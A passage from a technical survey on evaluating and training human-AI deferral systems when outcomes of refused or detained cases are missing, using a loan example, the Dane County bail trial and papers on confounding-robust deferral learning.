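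Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between agreement with the experts and accuracy on certain cases. The loss of accuracy is larger than it first appears in the table. Of the certain patients, 68% recovered, so a forecast of 68% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.218. Both networks trained on the expert estimates scored worse, because training also lowered the predictions for patients who did wake up. The strong setting lowered predictions even for patients whom every specialist had given more than a 1% chance.

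The last row of the table casts doubt on the new measure. Trees trained by counting every uncertain patient as a bad outcome came closer to the experts' estimates than trees trained on those estimates. Most of the estimates are near zero, so any model that predicts low numbers for everyone will be close to them. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the experts know. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates may be wrong.

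Panels also need to see what the original decision-maker saw. In the loan example, a panel with only the bank's records couldn't tell refused applicants in Group B from approved ones. Even if it knew that 35% of the whole group would default, it would expect 70 defaults among the 200 refused applicants instead of 120. The evaluator would then rate the model 6 points more accurate than the team, when the model is actually 4 points less accurate. Telling the panel who was refused might improve its estimates, but those estimates would then partly repeat the decision under evaluation.

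### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three loan officers, each right 90% of the time, all predict that an applicant will default, and default and repayment were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the chance of default is 99.9%. If they all apply the same rule, learned from the same manager, the chance is only 90%, because the second and third predictions add no information. Each officer's individual track record would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

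Experts can also agree on a decision without being certain of the outcome. With the bank's payoffs, lending to a group loses money if more than one in six of its applicants would default. Competent officers would therefore all refuse a group in which 20% would default. Amalgamation would label everyone in that group a defaulter, and 80% of those labels would be wrong even though every refusal was sensible. The labels are reasonable for training a model to predict whom to refuse, but they can't be used to estimate default rates.

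Sometimes experts agree on a decision for reasons unrelated to any prediction. Judges who all detain defendants ineligible for bail are following the law, so their agreement is not evidence about whether a particular defendant would fail to appear.

The most serious objection for an evaluator is that labels from agreement can't be used to find a mistake the experts share. The experts always score 100% against their own decisions, and a system trained on those labels will keep refusing the same cases, so no outcome will contradict it. Expert estimates are better because a new panel can disagree with the original decision, as the specialists did when they all gave 16% of the patients a chance of at least 1%. But an evaluator still can't use these estimates to find a mistaken belief that the whole profession holds.

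Amalgamation is therefore easiest to defend for training a model when the experts learned from outcomes they could see, perhaps in an earlier job or at another institution, and no law or company policy dictated their decisions. It isn't a sound basis for deciding whether the expert or the model is more accurate.

The bank could audit the labels by approving 60 applicants at random from those all its officers would refuse. If all 60 default, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the labels are right, at a cost of $30,000. If 12 repay, about 20% of the labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%. The audit should include enough people from any group that might face a shared prejudice. It can also concentrate on applicants rated low risk by a model trained only on observed outcomes because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, when such a model disagrees with confident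 experts, one of the two must be wrong.

Nobody could run that audit on patients who have already died. Elmer and colleagues instead included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists how those cases ended. They also showed the specialists 34 earlier cases again after at least a year to check whether their estimates were stable. The 30 recovered patients can only be used to test whether the specialists were too pessimistic. Adding patients who stayed unconscious despite continued treatment would also test whether they were too optimistic. If experts still disagree and there is no way to check who is right, Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that designers predict something else that would help doctors and whose true value can be known.

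## Running experiments and audits that reveal missing outcomes

An organisation that is still making decisions can collect some of the missing outcomes itself. A bank can lend to a few people it would normally refuse, and a hospital can test some patients whom doctors would normally send home. Milder experiments change only what the decision-maker sees, but even these can resolve comparisons that past records cannot.

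### Randomising what the decision-maker sees

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) study how judges decide on bail with and without an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm produces a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in randomly selected ones. The judge makes every final decision, so a court can run the experiment even where the law requires a human to decide.

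A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. We can identify only the first kind of mistake from the records, so we can't calculate the judge's error rate, whether or not the judge sees the recommendation.

The difference between the two error rates can be. Everyone who would stay out of trouble is either released, which is correct and visible, or given unnecessary bail, which is invisible. So in each group of cases

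share who would not offend = correct releases + unnecessary bail

The computer chose the groups at random, so the left-hand side is the same in both, apart from chance. If showing the recommendation raises correct releases by 3 points, it must lower unnecessary bail by 3 points. The change in the error rate is therefore

change in errors = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases not followed by a crime

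Both terms on the right come from people the judge released, whose outcomes are known. If unnecessary bail is ℓ times as bad as a release followed by a crime, the evaluator multiplies the last term by ℓ. The same cancellation made it possible to compare lenient and strict loan officers, but that comparison had to assume that cases reached officers more or less at random, which the experiment guarantees here.

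The judge can use any amount of private information without biasing the result, because the analysis doesn't require ignorability for the judge's decisions. However, the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. A judge who told an arrestee that the algorithm predicted reoffending might change that person's behaviour directly. Seeing the recommendation in one case also mustn't affect the judge's decisions in later ones. If the judge learned patterns in the algorithm's recommendations and applied them to cases where no recommendation was shown, decisions in the two groups would become more alike, and the experiment would understate the effect of the advice.

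### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on age and nine facts about criminal history. It scores the risk that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit.

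The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. Without seeing the recommendation, the judge departed from it in 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 points. Slides that Imai (2025) presented under the same title as the paper give the decisions and outcomes for new crimes:

| | Judge alone | Judge shown the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
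| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Releases followed by a crime fell by 1.1 points and correct releases rose by 0.7, so the recommendation reduced errors by about 1.7 points. The 95% interval on these raw counts runs from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. The counts are approximate because the overall rate of new crime is 28% in the slides and 25% in the published paper. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the features of each case, likewise find no significant change in any type of error. They call their estimates relatively precise. But on the raw counts, a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of several points, so the result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

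The best rule found for when to show the judge the recommendation is to show it only when the risk scores are fairly high and the PSA flags a risk of violence. This rule lowers the error rate by only about one percentage point. A related worst-case rule covers when the judge should follow the recommendation.

All these figures come from interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate the method rather than as the trial's final results.

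The results also depend on how the analysis defines a mistake. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, even if bail didn't prevent the crime. Bail can fail to prevent a crime because some arrestees pay and go free. In the slides, the judge alone gave cash bail to 238 people, and 53 of them committed a new crime anyway. Estimating whether bail prevented crimes would require stronger assumptions.

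### Scoring an algorithm that never decided a case

The court never let the PSA decide by itself, but its recommendation is on file for every case. The judge working alone and the PSA agreed on 659 of 943 cases, which can't affect the difference between their error rates. The disagreements were of two kinds:

- In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. The outcomes are known.
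- In 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. The outcomes are missing.

The judge was right about whichever of the 89 people would have offended, and the PSA was right about the rest. Anywhere from none to all of them might have offended, and they make up 9.4% of the total, so the difference in error rates is known only within a range about 19 points wide. In the other half of the trial, the judge overruled a recommendation to release in only 7.4% of cases, so fewer outcomes are missing among people the PSA would release. Random assignment makes these people comparable in both halves, which cuts the range to at most 15 points.

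The range therefore shrinks as the judge and algorithm agree more often, but the only disagreements that widen it are those where the algorithm would release someone the judge detained. If the algorithm were stricter than the judge in every disagreement, it would release only people whose outcomes are known, and the evaluator could calculate the difference exactly.

The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge did, without significantly reducing the number of releases followed by a crime or a missed court date. But whether it is less accurate overall depends on the outcome and on how the two mistakes are weighted. For new crimes, the judge is clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive for all arrestees taken together, although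 the PSA does significantly worse for non-white arrestees. In the earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes, so for violent crimes the judge is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad. They found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA was clearly better.

The same calculation works for any algorithm that can produce a decision for each past case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 also imposed unnecessary bail much more often than the judge in every group of arrestees they examined. The test used one prompt and a model from 2024, so the result isn't much of a guide to current models. The judge could also see a police affidavit and hear from a defence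 lawyer, while Llama 3 had only the PSA's inputs.

### A trial of the bank's deferral system

The range disappears if the trial includes a group of cases that the algorithm really does decide. Suppose the bank assigns 3,000 new applications at random, 1,000 to each of its three systems, and the results match the true rates in the loan example:

| Who decides | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Earnings |
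|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 740 | 666 | 74 | $29,600 |
| Team | 800 | 720 | 80 | $32,000 |
| Model | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | −$20,000 |

Compared with the officer, the team approves 6 more people who default and 54 more who repay. It therefore makes 48 fewer mistakes per 1,000, a true gap of 4.8 points. Compared with the model, it avoids 120 bad loans but turns away 80 good borrowers, a gap of 4.0 points. The officer's past records alone couldn't settle the second comparison.

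The trial also tests whether an officer who sees only Group B will judge it as before, which calculations from old records assume. With fewer files to read, the officer might be more careful. But without seeing ordinary applicants, the officer might also lose track of what one looks like.

But the trial is expensive and its results are inconclusive. The 95% intervals are 4.8 ± 5.5 points for the comparison with the officer and 4.0 ± 6.3 points for the comparison with the model, so both include zero. To exclude zero, the bank would need about 1,300 and 2,500 applications per system, respectively, and more to be reasonably sure of doing so. Letting the model decide 1,000 applications also costs the bank $52,000 compared with using the team. Most of the applicants in the trial are people whom all three systems would treat alike.

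### Predicting the effect of a model the trial didn't include

Developers update models much faster than anyone can run trials. For an algorithm that decides alone, the Dane County method can reuse an old trial. A model that advises a human is harder to evaluate, because its effect depends on how people respond to it. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, derive limits on the average outcome if decision-makers had used a new model instead. They rely on four assumptions:

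- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one for the same case.
- People trust a model more if it performs better on that kind of case. More trust makes outcomes better, or at least no worse, when the prediction is correct, and no better when it is wrong.
- One "neutral" prediction, such as no alert, has the same effect whatever the quality of the model. The method still works without this assumption, but the limits may be wider.
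- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a trial compared doctors who had no alerts with doctors who had alerts from an old model, and a new model flags 100 patients whom the old one didn't. Assume that a correct alert never lowers survival and a false alarm never raises it. Thirty of the patients are ill, and 80% of such patients survived without an alert, so between 80% and 100% of the 30 would survive with the new model. The other 70 are healthy, and 95% of such patients survived without an alert. The assumptions don't limit how much harm a false alarm can do, so anywhere from 0% to 95% of the 70 would survive with the new model. Across all 100 patients, survival could be anywhere from 24% to 96.5%.

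For each new alert, the average outcome is therefore bounded on one side only. If the new model gives no alert and a model in the trial didn't either, the neutral assumption gives the average outcome exactly. If the new model repeats an alert from the trial, the bounds depend on which model performs better on that kind of patient.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated judges and arrestees based on the Dane County data. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards appearing in court and subtracts a small penalty for bail. The last column shows how wide the range is under Chen and Oberst's earlier method, which ignores whether individual predictions are correct.

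| Experiment | Range for the new model | True value | Width | Width, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower alert threshold than in the trial | 0.430–0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| Newly trained risk score | 0.616–0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| No trial, few alerts | 0.624–0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| No trial, many alerts | 0.349–0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |
| No trial, few alerts, some true labels missing | 0.586–0.790 | 0.697 | 0.204 | 0.281 |

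The method is a clear improvement, and every range contains the true value. But the true values in the five experiments differ by only about 0.03, and the narrowest range is four times as wide. Ranges this wide could rule out a disastrous update, but would rarely show which of two reasonable models is better.

The simulated judges also reacted more strongly to alerts from a more precise model, as the method assumes. Real judges may do the opposite of what a model suggests. A trial with several models can reveal some violations of the assumptions. For example, the first assumption is false if outcomes for a group of cases were better with the model that was wrong about them than with the one that was right. Passing such a test doesn't prove the assumption will hold for the next model.

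The method works best when the true label is known for everyone in the trial and the prediction can't influence it. A diagnosis that doctors can confirm later may meet both conditions. Courts don't observe whether a detained person would have missed court, and banks don't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so they still have to find these missing outcomes first.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

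An audit goes directly to the cases with no outcome. The bank could run one as follows:

1. The officer decides every application in the usual way, and the bank records the decision.
2. A computer picks a random share of the refusals and approves them.
3. The bank handles these loans like any others and doesn't tell the officer which ones they are.
4. The evaluator applies inverse propensity weighting, with the known chance of selection as the propensity.

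The random choice of which refusals to reverse has to come after the officer has decided. An officer who could choose which refusals to reverse would pick the most promising ones, and an officer who expected a computer to reverse many refusals might start deciding differently.

In Group B, 60% of the refused applicants would default. For a 95% interval of plus or minus h around a default rate p, the bank needs about

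n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

audited loans. With p = 0.6 and h = 0.1, that is 93 loans, of which about 56 default. After counting the interest from the other 37, the audit costs the bank about $24,000. Halving the margin to 5 points would take 369 loans and about 221 defaults.

The team and the model differ only on these refused applicants, who are 20% of the total, so a default rate of 60% ± 10 points means the team is more accurate by 4 ± 4 points. This estimate is more precise than the one from the three-way trial, at less than half the cost of that trial's model group.

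A bank that cares about earnings needs far fewer loans, because a 60% default rate is far above the break-even rate of one in six. If 5 or more of 10 audited applicants default, the bank can be confident that lending to the rest would lose money. If the true rate is 60%, this happens about five times in six, and the 10 loans cost about $2,600. The size of an audit should therefore depend on the decision it informs, since the bank may not need a precise default rate.

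Auditing Group A even makes money. Only 10% of the 60 people refused there would default, so each audited loan earns $40 on average. A manager who expects every audit to lose money is assuming that the officer's refusals are right, which is what the audit is meant to check.

Real audits can be much larger. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, and about 1,300 of those loans went bad. An audit is slow as well as costly. If the bank reverses only 5% of its refusals in Group B, it will need more than 9,000 applications to collect 93 loans, and will then have to wait months or years to see who repays. By that time the applicant pool or the officer's standards may have changed.

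### Exploring one applicant at a time

A bank can adjust the size of an audit as results come in. Suppose it starts to receive applications from a new kind of customer, and thinks it equally likely that 95% or 65% of them repay. The average of the two is 80%, at which a loan has an expected loss of $20, so a bank that considered each applicant separately would refuse them all. But if 95% repay, each loan earns $70 on average. Twenty trial loans have an expected cost of $400 and would usually show which rate is right, since the bank would expect one default if 95% repay and seven if 65% do. If another 1,000 such applicants are on the way, the chance of earning about $70,000 from them easily justifies the $400.

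Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best way to do this for applicants with identical records. A success earns 1 − c, a failure costs c and a refusal earns nothing. With the bank's payoffs c is 5/6, the share of borrowers who have to repay for lending to break even. Let p be the current estimate of that share after n observations, including any the bank assumed at the start. The value of being in that position is

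V(n, p) = max{ p − c + γ × [ p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default) ], 0 }

where γ, a number below 1, is how much a gain from the next applicant is worth compared with one from the present applicant. The bank should lend as long as the first expression in the brackets is above zero. It includes the value of what the bank learns, so lending can be right even when p is below c.

Wei proves that the bank should start out lenient and become stricter as evidence accumulates, with its threshold approaching c. He also shows that once it is right to refuse one applicant, the bank should refuse everyone who follows, because a refusal produces no outcome and so leaves the estimate unchanged. If the first few borrowers happen to default, a bank following the best policy can therefore permanently refuse a group that would have been profitable.

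This result depends on discounting. Wei shows that if the bank cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, it should keep accepting applicants with some positive probability, however bad the evidence looks. Any short-term loss has a negligible effect on that average. The theorem gives the bank a reason to continue auditing, but it doesn't establish how high the probability should be.

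Wei describes the paper as work in progress, and its setting is much simpler than a real bank's. Each outcome arrives before the next decision, whereas a real bank may approve hundreds of people before the first default. The bank can run a separate policy for each group if there are only a few distinct groups, but extending the method to records with many features needs further work. Wei also raises the concern that the policy is unfair, because early applicants get the benefit of the doubt and later applicants with the same records may not.

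### Choosing which cases to randomise

A logging policy is the policy that collects the data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to choose one so that the data give the best estimate of how well another policy, called the target, would perform. The main example is a streaming service that recommends one item to each user. Each observed reward is weighted by the target policy's probability of choosing the recommended item, divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it.

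One simulation has 10,000 items and a target policy that chooses equally among the 10 best. If the logging policy picks items uniformly, 1,000 observations include only one recommendation of those 10 items on average, and that observation gets a weight of 1,000. The estimated success rate is then usually 0% or 100%, depending on whether that user accepted the recommendation. When the logging policy instead chose among the 10 items with the highest estimated appeal, 1,000 observations were enough to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform ones.

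Concentrating on promising items has a risk. If the early estimates are poor, the logging policy may leave out items that the target would choose, and overlap fails for them. How far to concentrate depends on what the evaluator knows beforehand:

- If nothing is known about the target or the rewards, uniform randomisation gives the smallest worst-case error.
- If both are known, the probability of each action should be proportional to the target's probability multiplied by the square root of the chance of a reward. The resulting estimate is more precise than one from running the target itself.
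- If there are several possible targets, the logging policy should cover all of them instead of favouring one.
- If the rewards are noisy estimates, the evaluator should pull them towards their average before using them.

These results come from theory and simulations of bandit feedback, where every action produces a reward. In lending, a refusal doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have repaid, so the principle carries over but the formulas don't directly. An evaluator who wants the overall default rate among refused applicants should audit each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the loan example, 100 audits would be split into about 16 in Group A and 84 in Group B. An evaluator who wants to compare the team with the officer should put all 100 in Group A, because the two systems treat Group B identically. To compare the team with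 the model, all 100 should go in Group B. A bank that hasn't decided which systems to compare has to spread its audits across both groups and accept less precision for each comparison.

### Where audits are unethical or unlawful

A bank that audits its refusals mostly risks its own money, but it can also harm borrowers. Wei points out that a default damages a person's creditworthiness. In Group B, about 56 of the 93 people audited would default. Many countries also require lenders to check that a borrower can afford the loan, which may rule out some audit approvals.

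Releasing a random share of the defendants whom judges would detain could lead to violent crimes against people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Some of those releases would also be illegal, for instance where the law makes defendants ineligible for bail. In medicine, a hospital might offer an extra blood test to a random sample of patients, but threading a catheter into the heart of someone with no sign of disease is much harder to justify. No researcher could continue life support at random against the wishes of a patient's family.

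Some people object to any element of chance in decisions this important, as Wei also mentions. The objection is weaker where chance already plays a part, as when an applicant's file could go to either a lenient or a strict officer, though nobody designed that lottery to produce useful data. The objection is stronger when a lottery exposes someone to a harm they would otherwise have avoided.

A court or hospital that cannot reverse decisions can still randomise information, as Dane County did. It can also limit audits to cases where the possible harm is small and use ranges for the others. Suppose affordability rules bar the bank from auditing 50 of the 200 people refused in Group B. Those 50 are 5% of all applicants, so the comparison between the team and the model remains uncertain by 5 points either way, however many of the other 150 the bank audits.

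## Learning a deferral rule from past decisions

The methods so far evaluate an already chosen deferral rule. A bank can also use its old records to find a rule, by scoring many combinations of model and deferral rule and keeping the one with the highest score. Scoring errors matter more in this search than in a single evaluation, because the search favors combinations that the scoring method overrates.

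### Valuing deferred and automated cases

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train a model and a deferral rule on records that contain the features X of each case, the action A that the expert took and the reward R that followed. They choose the model f and the deferral rule g that maximise

value = mean of [ g(X) · (R − C) + (1 − g(X)) · f(A | X) / e(A | X) · R ]

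Here g(X) is the probability of deferring the case, and C is the cost of the expert's time. The model would take the expert's action with probability f(A | X), and that action's propensity is e(A | X).

The value of a deferred case is the observed reward from the expert's decision, minus the cost of the expert's time. Inverse propensity weighting gives the value of an automated case, which counts in proportion to the model's probability of taking the same action as the expert.

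The estimated values of deferring and automating therefore rest on different assumptions. The estimate for deferring is correct as long as the expert keeps deciding as before, however much private information the expert uses, because the rule selects cases by their recorded features alone. The estimate for automating is correct only under ignorability and overlap.

### Two-stage and joint training

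In two-stage training, the developer first trains the model as if it would decide every case, then freezes it and trains the deferral rule. In joint training, the developer trains the model and the rule together, so the model can specialise in the cases it won't defer.

Suppose drug A is right for the 40 patients under 30 and the 35 patients over 60, while drug B is right for the 25 in between. The model and the deferral rule can each use only one age cutoff, and the doctor picks the right drug for 90% of patients at any age. A model trained alone does best by recommending drug A for everyone, which is right for 75 of the 100 patients. The best deferral rule for that model sends the 60 patients over 30 to the doctor, and the model and doctor together get 94 right on average.

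Joint training finds a better solution, in which the model gives drug A to patients under 30 and drug B to the rest, and the rule sends only the 35 patients over 60 to the doctor. The team now gets 96.5 right and uses much less of the doctor's time. On its own, this model would be right about only 65 patients, so a developer choosing the most accurate model would have rejected it.

### Choosing among several experts

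Gao and colleagues also let the rule choose which expert to defer to. A past case counts only towards the expert who handled it, and its weight is the probability that the new rule would choose that expert divided by the probability that the old assignment did. If a bank assigned applications to three officers with equal probability, each application's weight is three times the probability that the new rule would choose the officer who handled it. The method assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced which expert got each case, and that the same experts will be available in future.

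The objective as printed also divides the model's reward by the old assignment probability. With three randomly assigned experts, this would triple the model's reward, so a developer should drop that division.

### Results with simulated and real human answers

Gao and colleagues tested the methods against known answers by turning labelled datasets into bandit records. Each possible label became an action, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The first two rows of the table use three simulated experts, who were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The other rows use answers from real crowdworkers. The figures are total rewards on the test cases, minus the cost of each human decision.

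| Data (cost per human decision) | Human alone | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint, choosing the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene photographs, simulated (0.3) | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 | 408.3 |
| TMC texts, simulated (0.3) | 3,435.1 | 4,438.1 | 4,361.5 | 4,513.6 | 4,935.1 |
| MLC images, real (0.3) | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Focus sentences, real (0) | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
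| Focus sentences, real (0.1) | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| Focus sentences, real (0.3) | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

Joint training beat two-stage training in every row except the last, where the cost of human decisions is so high that the model does best alone. On the Focus sentences, when human time had no cost, the jointly trained team only matched a randomly chosen worker. Choosing which worker to consult raised the result further, to 270.4, and the rule learned to avoid a worker who was right only 64% of the time.

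The learned rule did worse than simply sending every case to the best of the five workers. That worker was right on 93% of sentences, so this policy would have earned about 279 on the 300 test sentences. It would also have done slightly better than the learned rule at a cost of 0.1. One person may not have time for every case, but the objective doesn't limit anyone's workload, so that constraint can't explain the learned rule's lower score.

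The benefit of deferral also shrank as the model improved. On the MLC images, joint training raised the reward by 12.7 for a network with 2 hidden units and by 8.7 for one with 8.

The reason is the ignorability assumption, which implies that an expert can't improve on the best possible model. Deferral can therefore help only if the model is too simple to find the best action. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have side information, but exclude it because it would violate ignorability. They leave the problem to future work.

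### The loan example in profits

Counting in units of $100, a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 5 and a refusal earns nothing. If the officer's time is free, the two groups are worth the following amounts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides | 216 | 80 |
| Model approves everyone, reweighted estimate | 240 | 160 |
| Model approves everyone, true value | 240 | −440 |

The officer earns 296 in total. The team earns 320, with 240 from the model in Group A and 80 from the officer in Group B. Reweighting gives the correct value for the team because the officer's refusals in Group A were random and the calculation uses the officer's recorded earnings for Group B.

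But reweighting again counts the refused applicants in Group B as if they were like the approved ones, so the estimated value of full automation is a gain of 400, when it actually loses 200. Training therefore produces a rule that approves everyone, which is the only one of the three systems that loses money.

Without the officer, the bank's best option would be to approve Group A and refuse Group B, for a total of 240. The officer's judgement in Group B is therefore worth 80, or $20 per application, which is the most the bank should pay for the officer's time there. Training on the reweighted records would give that judgement a negative value.

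### Optimising the worst case

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives a medical example of how much harm this kind of error can do. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among women taking hormones that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. A treatment rule learned from the observational records would probably have recommended the therapy to prevent heart disease.

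Kallus and Zhou instead look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as the current standard of care. They use the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far unrecorded information shifted the odds of each past decision. In Group B, ignorability lets each approved applicant stand for one refused applicant as well as for themselves. With a limit of Λ, each approved applicant can stand for anywhere from 1/Λ to Λ refused applicants. In symbols, if w is the ordinary weight 1/e(A | X), the true weight lies between

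1 + (w − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ · (w − 1)

If Λ is 6, each of the 20 defaulters the officer approved in Group B can stand for up to 7 people. That allows for 140 defaulters in the group, which is the true number.

The choice of baseline affects the result because the uncertainty cancels wherever the new policy and baseline agree. If the search can choose the baseline itself, the worst-case improvement can't fall below zero, because choosing the baseline gives an improvement of zero.

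This method cannot defer to a human. If refused applicants default at most Γ times as often as approved ones, approving all of Group B earns at least 280 − 120Γ. When Γ exceeds 2.33, this lower bound is negative, so the method refuses the whole group and forgoes the 80 that the officer would have earned.

### Adding deferral to the worst case

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, which also appeared in a conference version in 2025, add the option of deferring. With rewards in place of their losses, the objective is

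worst-case gain = mean of [ g(X) · (R − C) ] + lowest weighted mean of [ ((1 − g(X)) · f(A | X) − b(A | X)) · R ]

where b is the baseline policy. They take the weighted mean separately for each action and add the results. The uncertain weights apply only to the model and the baseline. The expert's recorded rewards need no weights, since deferring repeats what the expert did before.

Training alternates between two calculations:

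1. Find the worst weights for the current model and deferral rule. In the worst case, every weight is at one of its two limits, with high weights on the cases that lower the total most. The computer sorts the cases by their contribution and moves the dividing line until the weighted mean stops falling.
2. Hold those weights fixed and adjust the model and the deferral rule slightly to improve the result.

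Gao and Yin prove that if the true weights lie within the limits, the true gain is at least the calculated worst case minus an error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. A positive worst-case gain in a large enough sample therefore guarantees an improvement over the baseline. A similar calculation compares the team with the human working alone, and Gao and Yin suggest checking both results before using the system.

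In Group B, the officer is the better choice in the worst case once Γ exceeds 1.67, the same breakdown value as in the sensitivity analysis of earnings. The true multiple is 6, so the bank can choose correctly for this group without estimating it accurately.

The published algorithm is a little more cautious than its assumption requires, because it rescales the weights to add up to the right total, which can push some of them past their limits. If applied to Group B alone, it would switch to the officer at a limit of about 1.4 instead of 1.67. Gao and Yin list tighter bounds as future work.

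Their analysis also shows where deferral helps even if the model is perfect. A case should go to the human if the human's expected result with the unrecorded information, minus the cost of their time, is better than the model's expected result from the records alone. The officer meets this test in Group B, since no model could earn more than zero there.

### Evidence for worst-case training

Gao and Yin first tested the method on synthetic data in which hidden information could shift the odds of treatment by a factor of about 12. When the assumed limit on this shift was far too low, no method improved on the baseline of treating nobody. When the limit was close to the true value, the robust deferral system did better than both the human and the robust model without deferral. The robust model alone almost never did better than the human, whatever limit was assumed.

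The pattern was similar with 10,459 home-equity credit applications and with patients from a large stroke trial, each with three simulated decision-makers. The method worked best when the assumed limits were correct. Limits that were too wide reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it. The method also did well on the Focus sentences with real human answers, over a wide range of assumed limits, although the researchers had to create the confounding by deleting some of the records.

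The simulated experts were ideal for this method. They used hidden information about which treatment would work better, so more confounding always meant a more skilful expert. Real experts may act on unrecorded facts unrelated to the outcome, as most of the judges who overrode the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues seem to have done. The objective would still measure such an expert's poor results correctly. But a wide limit would also lower the model's worst case, and the system could then defer to an expert who is worse than the model.

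### The cost of caution

In the loan example, using a single Γ for all applicants means the bank never chooses the team if the officer's time is free. Approving everyone in Group A earns at least 276 − 36Γ, and the officer earns 216 there. So in the worst case the officer also does better in Group A once Γ exceeds 1.67, even though the officer's refusals there were random. As Γ rises, the bank goes straight from automating everything to deferring everything.

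Charging for the officer's time opens a gap between the two thresholds. At $5 per application, the officer is worth 186 in Group A and 60 in Group B:

| Γ | Approve all of Group A, worst case | Approve all of Group B, worst case | System chosen | True earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 160 | Model decides everything | −200 |
| 2 | 204 | 40 | Team | 300 |
| 3 | 168 | −80 | Officer decides everything | 246 |
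| 6 | 60 | −440 | Officer decides everything | 246 |

The bank gets the human–AI team only if it sets Γ between about 1.8 and 2.5. If it sets Γ to 6, the true value for Group B, the rule defers every application to the officer. This excess caution costs the bank 54, much less than the 500 it would lose by erring the other way and assuming ignorability. The comparison would favor caution less if the officer were less skilled or had no time for another 600 applications.

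A wide limit can also make the guarantee useless. A system that defers every case will never do worse than the human, but it saves the human no time.

The bank can be less cautious by setting Γ separately for each group. With Γ set to 1 for Group A and 6 for Group B, the bank would choose the team based on the worst case. Auditing refusals in Group A would help justify the lower value. For situations where hidden information mattered only in exceptional cases, Kallus and Zhou suggest limiting how far the weights depart from their ordinary values on average, as well as in each case. This rules out a worst case in which every decision was heavily confounded.

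Ben-Michael and colleagues, who ran the Dane County bail trial, don't use Γ. Their rule uses the algorithm's decisions for a group of cases only if their worst possible result beats the result of the human's decisions. If the algorithm would set cash bail for everyone in a group, the worst case depends only on people the judge released, whose outcomes are on record. If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the rule uses the algorithm's decisions when more than half of those people committed a crime.

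If the algorithm would release everyone in the group, the worst case is that all the people the judge detained would have offended. The rule then leaves these decisions with the judge, unless the other half of the trial shows that many such people can safely go free. The rule can therefore make a court stricter much more easily than more lenient. At the bank, where stricter means refusing more applicants, the same principle would leave both groups with the officer.

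### Deferring when the ranges overlap

Another approach measures how uncertain the choice between two actions is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, first calculate the range of average outcomes for each action under the marginal sensitivity model. They then train a model to match two targets:

- The target probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the two ranges divided by the length they cover together.
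- The target probabilities of the two actions depend on the distance between the midpoints of the ranges, and move closer to 50% as the ranges get wider.

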